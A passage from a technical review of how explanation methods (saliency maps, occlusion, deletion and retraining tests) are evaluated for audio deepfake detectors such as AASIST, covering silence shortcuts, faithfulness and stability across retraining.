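*Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2024) ranks phonemes by the credit they received. The researchers took 13,000 genuine utterances from LJSpeech, a corpus of read English, and generated 13,000 fakes with each of two synthesisers, Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2. A separate detector for each synthesiser classified nearly every test clip correctly. For each clip, they pooled the credit within every phoneme and kept only the phonemes with the most. Across the test set, fricatives (hissing sounds such as "s") ranked high for both synthesisers. Gupta and colleagues find this plausible because, in their experience, synthesisers have trouble with fricatives.

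They also removed the selected phonemes from the spectrogram and measured how far the detector's probability for its prediction fell. For Tacotron 2, the average drop was 0.10 with phonemes chosen by Integrated Gradients and 0.037 with phonemes chosen at random. For FastSpeech 2 it was 0.35 against 0.27, so removing random phonemes had about three quarters as much effect. They picked the pooling rule that worked better for each synthesiser, which favours their method. The test supports the choice of phonemes within a clip, but they never removed the fricatives as a group.

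Taylor and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, computing their phoneme-level Grad-CAM maps for all 680,774 clips of the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set. Their detector, a small convolutional classifier on a frozen WavLM encoder, had an EER of 8.52%. They looked at the 25 phonemes (counting pauses as one) that received the most credit for "spoofed", and the credit for each varied significantly between attacks.

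In a sample this large, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the researchers also estimated how much of the variation in each phoneme's credit is associated with the attack. The largest share was 13.5%, for the vowel in "go", compared with 11.5% for the vowel in "bed" and 10.1% for "s". Even for the vowel in "go", most of the variation therefore has other sources, and the speaker seems to be one. The phonemes with the most credit differed markedly between speakers, and for 15 of the 16 attacks the detector's spoof probability differed between male and female voices.

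The map for "bona fide" tended to peak near the boundary between two sounds, at a median distance of about 10 to 15 milliseconds, and the map for "spoofed" peaked further inside a sound. Taylor and colleagues infer that the detector uses transitions to recognise natural speech and steady sounds to recognise fakes. But an encoder frame lasts about 20 milliseconds, which is longer than that median distance, and the automatic alignment adds further errors.

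In Grad-CAM maps, pauses received between 7% and 25% of the credit on average, depending on the attack. For A20, an attack that joins recorded pieces of speech and adds a Malafide filter, pauses received 25% of the credit for "bona fide" and 21% of the credit for "spoofed". For A21, a neural synthesiser, the shares were 7% and 8%. The detector's EERs on the two attacks were similar, at 5.5% and 6.5%. Taylor and colleagues say that Grad-CAM does not establish causes, and they leave tests that remove phonemes to future work.

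### Three detectors with similar accuracy and different cues

Staněk and colleagues combined maps, human labels and interventions in one study. Their three detectors all use a WavLM Base+ encoder and differ in the classifier on top. AASIST uses graph attention. CA-MHFA (context-aware multi-head factorized attentive pooling) condenses the frames with several attention heads that take neighbouring frames into account. SLS (sensitive layer selection) learns how much weight to give each layer of the encoder. On ASVspoof 5 their EERs were 4.06%, 5.26% and 3.98%, respectively.

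The researchers selected 100 clips from the evaluation set. All three detectors classified 60 of them correctly and 20 wrongly, in both cases with high confidence. The other 20 were close to the threshold, and all three detectors gave them the same label. The sample therefore contains no clip that the detectors labelled differently.

Three researchers with experience of deepfake speech spent about 40 hours in total listening to the clips on headphones and labelling them. They viewed each detector's Integrated Gradients curve beside the spectrogram and marked the segment with the highest credit. They gave it a label such as silence, breath, phoneme articulation or codec noise, and rated how concentrated the credit was. The paper does not report how often the three agreed.

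Attribution scores for **AASIST** were mostly scattered across the clip, but the highest were often in quiet stretches. Unusually clean silence and abrupt changes in the background noise both counted strongly towards "spoofed".

**CA-MHFA** had narrow peaks on individual speech sounds, such as robotic phonemes, consonant bursts and unnatural transitions. It was particularly sensitive to "s" and other fricatives, which also stood out in the phoneme studies.

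Attribution for SLS was widely spread, with peaks at unnatural cuts and at word endings that lacked natural reverberation. SLS also responded to missing frequency bands.

These descriptions are tendencies. On one spoofed clip, the top cue was an "s" for AASIST, an "e" for CA-MHFA, and the end of a word plus the following silence for SLS. The detectors agreed more often on natural breathing, which they all treated as evidence of bona fide speech, although a fake with convincing breaths could also benefit from this. All three also struggled with heavily compressed audio, which accounted for most of their confident errors. Staněk and colleagues conclude that the detectors complement each other, but combining their scores lowered the EER only from 3.98% for the best single detector to 3.77%.

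To check the labels, the researchers altered the entire evaluation set in four ways:

- Silence masking replaced 90% of each non-speech frame in the encoder's output with the average silence of genuine recordings.
- Phoneme masking replaced the loudest speech frames with the average of their nearest unmasked neighbours.
- Spectral masking cut the energy between 1,000 and 1,600 Hz to a tenth.
- Compression of the dynamic range turned down loud passages and raised everything else, including background noise.

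Each cell below gives percentages for AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS, in that order. The last two columns use each detector's original threshold.

| Change | EER | Fakes accepted | Genuine clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06 / 5.26 / 3.98 | same as the EER | same as the EER |
| Silence masking | 5.08 / 5.32 / 4.54 | 99.99 / 5.50 / 47.01 | 0.01 / 5.19 / 0.90 |
| Phoneme masking | 17.81 / 5.17 / 4.03 | 22.41 / 5.12 / 5.64 | 8.73 / 5.20 / 3.20 |
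| Spectral masking | 4.53 / 5.55 / 4.53 | 3.97 / 4.83 / 4.30 | 4.48 / 6.05 / 4.52 |
| Dynamic range compression | 6.78 / 7.67 / 7.32 | 4.61 / 3.86 / 4.18 | 8.38 / 11.93 / 9.82 |

With the silence masked, AASIST accepted practically every fake, but its EER rose by only one percentage point, so it still ranked genuine clips above fakes almost as well as before. The mask pushed all the scores towards "bona fide", including those of genuine clips, and an operator who reset the threshold would have lost little accuracy. Non-speech frames clearly influence the level of AASIST's scores, but this is a narrower conclusion than that of Staněk and colleagues, who take the accepted fakes as direct confirmation that AASIST evaluates the background between words. Most of the information that separates fake from real must lie elsewhere, unless it survived in the 10% of each frame that the mask left in place.

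Phoneme masking produced nearly the opposite of what the attribution maps suggested. It did not affect CA-MHFA, the detector whose maps highlighted speech sounds, but it more than quadrupled AASIST's EER. The researchers attribute this increase to AASIST treating the smoothed frames as an artificial edit, and so as a sign of spoofing. That should have raised the spoof scores of fakes, but the share of fakes that AASIST accepted rose from 4.06% to 22.41%. The researchers suggest that CA-MHFA shifted its focus to consonants and word boundaries that the mask had not touched. This is possible, since the mask covered only the loudest frames and fricatives are usually quieter than vowels, but it would mean that the test did not remove the cue it was meant to check.

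Spectral masking raised the EER of all three detectors by 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the result is weak evidence that spectral integrity plays a special role in SLS. The compression result is more convincing because the annotators had noticed genuine clips with flattened energy that scored as fakes, and deliberately flattening the energy made every detector reject more genuine speech. This matters to a newspaper because voice messages have often passed through a lossy codec before anyone analyses them.

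### Silence and other shortcuts

The clean pauses that AASIST responds to may be a sign of synthesis or an accident of the data. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a cue that correlates with the label in the training data only because of how those data were produced, and that the detector's internal representation encodes. It distinguishes shortcuts from domain shift, such as a new telephone codec, which can degrade even a detector that has learned the right cues.

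Silence is a well-documented shortcut in ASVspoof 2019 LA. The genuine clips are recordings, which normally include some silence before and after the speech. Speech synthesisers usually produce none because developers tend to trim it from the training data, as Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) explain in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) measured a median leading silence of 0.77 seconds in the genuine evaluation clips and 0.05 seconds in the spoofed ones.

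Converted speech mostly lacks this cue, because it starts from a real recording and keeps its pauses. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that silence takes up about 40% of genuine clips on average, a similar share of converted clips, and a much smaller share of most synthesised clips. A different collection process can reverse the cue. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that in FakeAVCeleb, a set of manipulated videos, the clips with fake audio are the ones that begin with silence.

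Müller and colleagues measured how informative the cue is by training a small network on only the duration of the leading silence. It reached an EER of 15.1% on the evaluation set. When they trained a recurrent network on unaltered clips and trimmed the silence from both ends of only the evaluation clips, its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. Zhang and colleagues exploited the same weakness in an attack that added silence to the start and end of fake clips.

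Researchers found this shortcut by measuring the data, and Ge and colleagues presented their 2021 map of PC-DARTS as agreeing with earlier findings. Attribution can help show which verdicts a shortcut affects. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes an ensemble of small detectors, each built for one kind of artefact, and an added detector that uses only the duration of silences. On an attack that combines the Tacotron 2 synthesiser with the WaveRNN vocoder, the silence detector gave very strong evidence of a fake, while the others gave little. Elabid and Arar's experiments confirm this attribution by intervention, since trimming raised the EER on the same attack by 16.7 to 24.3 points, more than on any other.

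Müller and colleagues point out that a synthesiser is unlikely to reproduce the background noise of a real pause perfectly, so a detector may legitimately use the difference. They object to detectors using the duration of silence. Zhang and colleagues used masking to separate the effects of duration and content, and found that the proportion of silence mattered most for detecting synthesised speech and the content of the silence for detecting converted speech. An attribution map that highlights a clip's pauses therefore does not show whether the detector is using their duration or their background noise.

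Rubio and colleagues tested whether more data or different training removes the dependence on silence. They added four seconds of digital silence to the start of the spoofed clips in the 2019 evaluation set and measured the change in detection cost, a weighted error rate. For a detector trained with ordinary noise augmentation, the detection cost rose to about 65 times the original. It still showed a 17-fold increase when the ASVspoof 5 training data, which contain the same imbalance, were added. For a detector whose training included trimmed clips, it rose by only half.

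These ratios exaggerate the difference. The first detector's cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.26, while the cost of the detector trained with trimming rose from 0.203 to about 0.30. The second detector's training also added reverberation, codecs and other distortions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of trimming. The detectors take about four seconds of audio, so four seconds of silence at the start may also have pushed most of the speech out of the input.

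Elabid and Arar isolated the effect of trimming more cleanly by freezing a WavLM encoder and training the same small classifier on its output twice, once on unaltered ASVspoof 2019 clips and once on clips with the silence at both ends removed. A classifier that used only silence durations had an EER of 18.8% to 23.4% on ASVspoof 2019 but 49% to 58% on In-the-Wild, which is about chance or worse. The fake clips in In-the-Wild have the longer leading silence.

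For the fourth layer of the encoder, training and testing on unaltered clips gave an EER of 1.48% on the benchmark and 18.26% on In-the-Wild. Training and testing on trimmed clips gave 5.99% and 15.08%. Choosing a classifier by its benchmark score alone would therefore mean choosing the one that did worse on outside recordings. The gain from trimming on In-the-Wild ranged from 2.0 to 4.4 points across the six main configurations, but it is less certain than the loss on the benchmark. With only 54 speakers in each class, the gain was statistically clear in three of the six.

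## Whether an explanation is faithful to the detector

The masking tests of Staněk and colleagues did not always confirm the attribution maps that prompted them, so a map can be wrong about the detector it explains. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the detector used to reach its verdict, and plausible if it makes sense to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two.

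Suppose the newspaper's detector labels the politician's message as spoofed because its pauses are too clean, but the map highlights a slightly metallic "s". The editor plays back the "s", hears something odd and believes the map, which is plausible but wrong. Now suppose that a detector has learned from ASVspoof 2019 that genuine clips begin with silence, and it accepts a clip because of the half second before the first word. A faithful map would highlight that silence. The editor might take this for a malfunction, but the map would correctly show that the detector depends on a shortcut.

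Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. With the politician's message, such an explanation would lead lawyers to argue about the "s" when the detector had relied on the pauses.

They conclude that people should not judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation's usefulness is not evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the model worked.

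Listening tests can show whether an explanation of fake speech is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the detector. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*, gave attribution maps to a multimodal language model, which then described what was wrong with each spoofed clip. Twenty listeners, who knew that every clip was spoofed, rated 600 descriptions from 1 to 5. With the full set of maps from one detector, the descriptions averaged 3.90 for correctness and 3.75 for support in the audio. Descriptions written from the audio alone averaged 3.15 and 1.75. The researchers had told the language model to prioritize the sound and treat the maps as supporting evidence, so a description could satisfy listeners and still leave out whatever had moved the detector's score.

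### The deletion test

If a map is faithful, removing the parts it ranks highest should lower the score quickly. The deletion test, which *RISE* (2018) proposed for image classifiers, removes parts from highest-ranked to lowest and records the score after each removal. A low average score indicates a good map.

A hypothetical clip has five segments that contribute 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 to its spoof score of 1. The table compares three maps that each rank the segments differently.

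| Contributions in order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 removals | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 (correct map) | 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.48 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 (reversed map) | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.72 |

Removing segments in random order gives a mean of 0.5 on average. The second map is therefore hardly better than chance, although it correctly puts the empty segment last.

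*RISE* pairs this with an insertion test, which starts from an empty input and adds the parts back, highest credit first. A higher mean is better, and the correct map gets 0.72 while the second map gets 0.52. Each insertion mean here is 1 minus the deletion mean because the segments contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that erasure tests assume such independence and that critics have questioned that assumption with good reason. In a real detector, the value of one vowel can depend on whether the others are present, so the two tests can favour different maps.

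A detector's confidence also affects the result. If every contribution in the example doubles but the score cannot exceed 1, the correct order gives 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. The mean rises from 0.28 to 0.40, although the map is as good as before. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that this saturation distorted the deletion test on detectors of manipulated face images, and replaced the test with a measure based on how the map ranks regions.

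By that measure, Grad-CAM maps were more faithful for the image generators whose fakes the detector recognised better, with a correlation of 0.94. If speech detectors behave the same way, their maps are least trustworthy for fakes from an unfamiliar synthesiser, which the detector is also most likely to miss.

### Clips unlike any in the training data

The main objection to the deletion test also applies to occlusion. A clip with parts cut out is unlike anything in the training data, and this alone can lower the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes this argument to Hooker and colleagues, who applied it to classifiers in general.

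Testing an explanation by removing the audio it marks as important is especially unreliable for spoofing detectors, because the gap this leaves can itself be a sign of spoofing. Replacing a segment with digital silence creates an abrupt edge and a perfectly empty pause. Removing the evidence that a recording is fake may therefore raise its spoof score, which would make a correct map look wrong. Li and colleagues argue similarly that masking parts of a spectrogram disturbs the alignment of the waves and adds strong digital artefacts.

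Their alternative is to raise the amplitude of the highlighted region by only 1%, measure how much the detector's output changes, and divide by the region's area in time and frequency. Regions chosen with the help of LIME scored 327 times as high as regions that the language model chose from the audio alone, and regions chosen with Integrated Gradients scored 9 times as high.

The method avoids holes but has other problems. Dividing by area favours small regions, and Li and colleagues themselves describe LIME's regions as often too narrow. A 1% change also works much like a gradient, so a decisive region can get a result near zero if the detector's score has levelled off.

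Another remedy is to train a new model on the masked data, so that masked clips are no longer unfamiliar to it. In ROAR (remove and retrain), the experimenter masks the highest-ranked features throughout the data, trains a new model and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random masking. If the map is good, masking its highest-ranked features should reduce accuracy more than random masking does. In the reverse test, the experimenter keeps only the highest-ranked features and measures how much a new model can still learn.

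Channing, Sock and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Real-World Audio Deepfake Detection*, ran something like the reverse test on an ensemble of decision trees with 37 hand-designed features. They ranked the features by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each one's values. An ensemble retrained on only the top three, one of which was loudness, classified 70% of six-second clips correctly, compared with 89% for the full set, so those three features carry much of the information but not all of it.

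Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it tests a new detector instead of the one being explained. For example, a map may correctly show that a detector relies on pauses. A new detector trained on clips without pauses may learn to use the vowels and do just as well, so the correct map fails the test. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) uses image experiments to identify another flaw. ROAR removes the features with the highest positive credit, but features with negative credit can overlap the object and still reveal it to the new model. Ranking features by the absolute value of their credit fixed this and brought accuracy 6% below the level for random removal.

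No test has settled whether an explanation is faithful to the detector. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) cites an earlier comparison that found "alarmingly low agreement" among tests that do not retrain the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Listening with Attention* (2026) ran deletion and insertion tests on a speech recogniser and presents the results as support for its maps, not as proof.

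### The partial-spoof test

Partially spoofed recordings can be used to test a map without altering the clip. The PartialSpoof data set labels which stretches of each clip are fake. If a detector classifies a clip as spoofed, a good map should give those stretches more weight than the genuine speech around them.

The result depends on how the experimenter scores the match between an explanation and the labels. Li and colleagues compared the time ranges in their generated descriptions with the stretches labelled as fake. Descriptions written from the audio alone had the highest average overlap (0.269), because the language model marked very long intervals. Only 4.9% of those intervals lay entirely inside a fake stretch. With LIME maps, the overlap fell to 0.157, but 81% of the intervals lay entirely inside a fake stretch.

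A more basic weakness is that the labels mark the region the forger changed, which may not be the region the detector used. Suppose a forger replaces one word and the background noise changes at the cut. If the detector reacts to that change, a faithful map will highlight the cut and some genuine audio before it, and will lose points on the test. A map that highlights the whole replaced word will get a perfect score although it is wrong about the detector.

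This is a real possibility, since detectors trained on such clips seem to respond mainly to the joins. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness with human-provided labels for a similar reason: the labels reflect what the model should have used, which biases the test towards plausibility.

### Attention roll-out and occlusion

Channing and colleagues also tried two ways of explaining transformer detectors, but without a test of faithfulness. They fine-tuned an Audio Spectrogram Transformer and a wav2vec model on ASVspoof 5 and applied occlusion to the first and attention roll-out to the second. Roll-out multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers:

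W = W⁽¹⁾W⁽²⁾…W⁽ᴸ⁾

The row of W for the summary token shows how much attention reaches that token from each moment of the recording. Unlike GATR, roll-out does not use gradients, so its map is the same whether the analyst asks about "spoofed" or "bona fide". It therefore cannot show whether a moment counted for or against the detector's decision.

For occlusion, the researchers moved a box 200 time steps long and 50 frequency bands high across the spectrogram and measured the change in the predicted probability. For every clip length they tried, the largest changes came at the start of the padding, the filler added after the recording ends. They call this result unhelpful and suggest that the transformer stores information about the whole clip at fixed positions. If so, the map may be faithful to the detector even though it looks odd. But the detector may also have always received the same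 filler there and reacted to an unfamiliar value in the box, which would make the map an artifact of the test.

The roll-out maps seemed more useful because they picked out short groups of frames, each about 20 milliseconds long, that an analyst could listen to. But this is a judgement of plausibility. The comparison does not show which method is more faithful, because Channing and colleagues report no deletion scores for either method and used the methods on different detectors with different inputs. *Visual and Aural Explanations for Transformer-Based Deepfake Detection*, which also adapts roll-out and occlusion to audio, reports that the best-performing detectors often attend to unintuitive features. An analyst who discarded every odd-looking map would probably discard some faithful ones.

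### Four methods on one detector

Grinberg and colleagues tested faithfulness when they introduced GATR, comparing it with Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP and Deep SHAP on the combined wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST model. The model's EER was 0.2% on the ASVspoof 2019 LA evaluation set, 10.8% on In-the-Wild and 6.6% on PartialSpoof.

The four methods disagreed about what the detector used. The researchers divided every clip into speech and non-speech with a voice activity detector and compared the average credit each method gave to the two parts. Over the whole ASVspoof 2019 set, Grad-CAM gave more credit to speech for both genuine and spoofed clips, while Deep SHAP gave more to non-speech. At most one of these methods can be right about which part mattered more to the detector, so the researchers used six measures of faithfulness to choose between the methods.

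Two of the measures resemble the deletion test. In the positive test, the researchers replaced the highest-credit moments with noise, from 10% to 90% of the clip, and computed the detector's EER at each step. If the map is good, the EER should rise sharply. In the negative test, they replaced the lowest-credit moments, which should leave the EER low. They chose noise over silence because the detector's training data included noisy clips, so the altered clips differ less from what it was trained on.

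For the other four measures, they multiplied the waveform by the map, which made moments with low map values quieter. Average Increase and Average Gain improve when the detector's confidence rises after this change, and Average Drop worsens when it falls. Input Fidelity is the share of clips whose classification stays the same. Each cell below lists the ASVspoof 2019 result first and the In-the-Wild result second.

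| Measure | Better | Grad-CAM | GradientSHAP | Deep SHAP | GATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, area under the EER curve | higher | 9.89 / 32.78 | 24.22 / 42.41 | 15.44 / 39.80 | 14.56 / 25.75 |
| Negative test, area under the EER curve | lower | 7.14 / 26.48 | 6.72 / 18.16 | 10.64 / 23.28 | 2.22 / 12.74 |
| Average Increase | higher | 67.54 / 60.33 | 63.21 / 60.67 | 58.89 / 58.96 | 75.29 / 65.44 |
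| Average Drop | lower | 5.68 / 29.96 | 9.43 / 26.16 | 10.57 / 26.35 | 0.35 / 21.98 |
| Average Gain | higher | 34.18 / 44.70 | 35.15 / 47.10 | 32.79 / 47.03 | 32.09 / 43.54 |
| Input Fidelity | higher | 0.945 / 0.736 | 0.959 / 0.669 | 0.882 / 0.541 | 0.998 / 0.938 |

GATR was best on four of the six measures on both data sets, and Grinberg and colleagues chose it by majority vote. It was very good at finding the parts of the input that the detector didn't need. But on the positive test, which is closest to the deletion test, it came third on ASVspoof 2019 and last on In-the-Wild. It was also last on Average Gain on both data sets.

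Counting the measures on which a method does best also hides how much those measures overlap. A map equal to 1 everywhere would leave the waveform unchanged and so score perfectly on Average Drop and Input Fidelity without singling out anything. GATR's maps are smoother than those of the SHAP methods because GATR computes only one value per encoder frame, and this smoothness may have helped it on both measures. Another reasonable criterion would be the gap between the positive and negative tests, which shows how well a map separates important moments from unimportant ones. GradientSHAP has the widest gap on both sets, at 17.5 against 12.3 for GATR on ASVspoof 2019 and 24.3 against 13.0 on In-the-Wild.

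The researchers set GradientSHAP aside mainly because, on PartialSpoof, it assigned less importance per moment to fake stretches than to genuine ones, while the other three methods did the opposite. However, the paper rescales each method's result by its own largest value, so the figures (−1 for GradientSHAP and +1 for the others) show only the direction of the difference.

Two further measures suggest that the difference was small. One is the share of a map's credit that falls in the fake stretches, and the other is the share of its highest-ranked moments that do. The rescaled results imply that fake stretches make up about 41% of the audio, so a map that ignored the detector entirely would get roughly 0.41 on both. The four methods got the following:

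| Share inside the fake stretches | Grad-CAM | GradientSHAP | Deep SHAP | GATR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Highest-ranked moments | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

Only GATR's 0.51 is clearly above that level. The other maps could still be faithful, because the detector may not have relied much on the fake stretches.

The study's findings about speech sounds and voice onsets come from GATR alone, so the choice of method matters. In its maps, quiet speech received the most credit in the fake clips of ASVspoof 2019 and the least in those of In-the-Wild. A method whose results for speech and non-speech differ from GATR's could well have given different patterns.

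### An explainer trained on real and vocoded speech

The labels in PartialSpoof mark only stretches of time. In *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed reference using vocoders, which turn a spectrogram or similar representation into sound. They used data sets in which a vocoder resynthesised each genuine recording from its own spectrogram. Each copy has the same speaker, words and timing as the original, so any difference between the two should come from the vocoder.

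To mark those differences, they smoothed both spectrograms, divided the absolute difference in each cell by the original's value, and kept the 5% of cells with the largest results as a mask. They then trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, to generate this mask for a new fake. One version, SpecSegDiff, uses the fake's spectrogram, and the other, ADDSegDiff, uses the activity in six transformer layers of a trained detector, again wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST.

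The researchers compared both with three post-hoc methods on the same detector. The F1 score below combines the share of highlighted cells that are in the mask with the share of the mask that is highlighted, and 100 is a perfect match. Each table entry gives the result for VocV4, a data set with four vocoders, and then for LibriSeVoc, which has six.

| Method | F1 | Average Drop (lower is better) | Input Fidelity (higher is better) |
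|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 6.50 / 4.24 | 95.35 / 92.74 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| GradientSHAP | 7.31 / 5.82 | 91.03 / 81.22 | 0.08 / 0.12 |
| AttnLRP | 8.30 / 4.15 | 96.38 / 92.06 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
| ADDSegDiff | 45.69 / 49.65 | 68.34 / 85.06 | 0.31 / 0.10 |
| SpecSegDiff | 55.34 / 49.33 | not measured | not measured |

A map that highlighted a random 5% of the cells would have an F1 of about 5, so the post-hoc methods did little better than chance at finding the vocoder's traces. This was true even of AttnLRP, whose settings the researchers had picked to match the masks. They also compared two fakes made from the same recording. One vocoder had left traces mainly at low frequencies, and the other in the non-speech at the start. The post-hoc maps for the two looked alike, and the researchers suspect that the maps follow the speech content rather than the artefacts.

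A low F1 can also mean that the detector uses cues that the mask leaves out. The mask contains only the largest differences in magnitude after smoothing, which the researchers chose because people are more likely to recognise dense regions. If a detector relied on phase errors or on many slight differences, even a perfectly faithful map would get a low F1.

The last two columns of the table come closer to testing faithfulness. For these, the researchers kept the highlighted parts of the fake and filled in the rest from the genuine recording, which avoids holes and most of the distortion. If a map has found what makes the detector classify the clip as fake, the detector should still do so after this change. With the post-hoc methods it rarely did. With ADDSegDiff it did for 31% of the VocV4 clips but only 10% of the LibriSeVoc clips, where GradientSHAP reached 12% and also had a smaller drop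 in confidence. The claim that ADDSegDiff is more faithful than the post-hoc methods therefore holds on one of the two data sets.

Grinberg and colleagues also argue that the detector must use the marked regions, because ADDSegDiff can produce the mask from the detector's internal activity alone. This does not follow, because a large pretrained encoder keeps a great deal of information about a recording, and the classifier after it may not use most of it. SpecSegDiff produces masks that are about as accurate or better from the spectrogram, without using any detector. Its map could help an editor find where a vocoder left traces, but it would describe the recording rather than explain the detector's decision.

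## Whether an explanation holds up when the model or the recording changes

Even if the newspaper's map of the politician's message is faithful to its detector, the editor may ask whether the map would look the same if the developer had retrained the detector or someone had slightly altered the recording. An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when something changes that shouldn't matter. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a method that highlighted the first half second of every clip would be perfectly stable but unfaithful to any detector that used the words.

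A change in the map is not always a fault. Faithful maps of Elabid and Arar's two classifiers should differ, because only one classifier was trained on clips with their silences intact. But neither map then supports a general claim about what spoofing detectors use. Taylor and colleagues' findings about vowels and pauses have the same limit, because they come from a single detector.

### Training the same model again

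Shen and colleagues call stability "reliability" and distinguish it from "validity", which largely overlaps with faithfulness. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 for three tasks: identifying a speaker's gender, the speaker, and the intent of a spoken command. For each task they trained nine versions, changing only the random seed, and the nine agreed on nearly every test clip. They then took the 20% of each clip that received the most credit in each version's explanation and measured how much of it any two versions had in common. Two unrelated explanation maps would share about 20% by chance.

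Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable method, but its overlap was still below 50% for most tasks. LIME, applied to 10-millisecond spans, was barely better than chance in most cases. Summing the attribution scores within frames or words did not help. The overlap became acceptable only when the researchers removed whole words from spoken commands, a task where the answer depends on particular words.

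Shen and colleagues treat low overlap as a weakness of the methods, assuming that models with the same starting point and the same predictions use the same features. That assumption may be wrong for gender recognition, because a speaker's gender is audible throughout an utterance, so two versions could rely on different moments and both maps could be faithful. Spoofing detection is probably more like gender recognition than command recognition, since a vocoder can leave traces throughout a clip, but the study did not include a spoofing detector.

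### Two detectors with the same back end

Staněk and colleagues kept the type of encoder and changed the classifier on top of it. Gavin_Lee's audit *Watching the Wrong Thing*, posted in August 2026, did the reverse. It examined AASIST and SSL-AASIST using the same nine questions. AASIST has about 298,000 parameters and starts with 70 fixed filters. SSL-AASIST replaces the filters with XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0 with about 300 million parameters. Both use the same graph-attention back end and the same labelled training data, ASVspoof 2019 LA. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the training of SSL-AASIST also included RawBoost, which distorts the training clips.

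In the table, "familiar data" means ASVspoof 2019 and "new data" means ASVspoof 5.

| Question | AASIST | SSL-AASIST | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does confidence show when the detector is wrong? | yes, on familiar data | yes, on familiar data | carried over |
| After an attack reverses the verdict, does evidence of spoofing remain inside the network? | yes on familiar data, but not reliably on new data | same pattern | carried over |
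| Does one direction in the internal activity control the verdict? | yes | yes | carried over |
| Can an attack easily make genuine speech look spoofed? | yes | only on new data | held conditionally |
| Which branch carries the verdict, frequency or time? | no strong preference | time | reversed |
| Which summaries does the final layer use most? | averages and master nodes | maxima | reversed |
| Why does the detector fail on new data? | the representation loses information | the threshold is in the wrong place | reversed |
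| Can an attacker get around the layer that decides the verdict? | open to testing | the best layer for monitoring is also the deciding one | could not be asked |
| Which frequencies carry the evidence? | no single band | the layer has no frequency axis | could not be asked |

All three reversals appeared on unaltered audio, so adversarial attacks do not explain them. The number of reversals depends on how the questions are worded. Confidence counted as having "carried over" because it was informative for both detectors on familiar data, but SSL-AASIST made only seven errors there. On new data, AASIST wrongly rejected about 70% of genuine speech, and its average confidence was higher for those rejections than for the genuine clips it accepted. SSL-AASIST's confidence distinguished its wrong rejections from its correct acceptances slightly better than chance.

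AASIST has 23 internal nodes that correspond to known frequency bands, but SSL-AASIST has 42 abstract dimensions in their place. Because the audit looked for frequency use in these internal components, it could not test which frequencies SSL-AASIST relies on. An analyst could still test this by filtering frequencies out of the recording and observing SSL-AASIST's score.

AASIST and SSL-AASIST fail on new data for different reasons. With their original thresholds, AASIST misclassified 37.4% of held-out clips and SSL-AASIST 28.7%. Moving the threshold cut SSL-AASIST's errors to 4.2% but AASIST's only to 28.9%. Retraining the final layer as well reduced AASIST's errors only to 23.0%. A simple classifier trained on the input to that layer separated genuine from spoofed clips almost perfectly for SSL-AASIST and much less well for AASIST, so AASIST had lost information earlier in the network. SSL-AASIST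 may have had an advantage, because the genuine speech in ASVspoof 5 comes from a collection that was also part of XLS-R's pretraining data.

Gavin_Lee compared the branches by replacing the activity in one branch with activity from a clip of the other class and measuring how far the verdict moved, then inserted random numbers with the same mean and spread as a control. In SSL-AASIST's time branch, the replacement had an effect of 0.895 and the random numbers had an effect of 0.645, so only the remaining 0.250 reflects the class of the clip. The corresponding figure for SSL-AASIST's frequency branch was 0.008, while AASIST's two branches were almost equal, at 0.306 for time and 0.312 for frequency.

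### What the final layer uses

The reversal in the final layer is the easiest to check, because it needs no attribution method. Both detectors condense a clip into 160 numbers, in five blocks of 32. Two blocks hold the maximum and the average over the time nodes, two hold the same for the frequency nodes, and one comes from the master nodes, which gather information from both branches. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, once for "bona fide" and once for "spoofed". The average gap between genuine and spoofed clips is therefore an exact sum:

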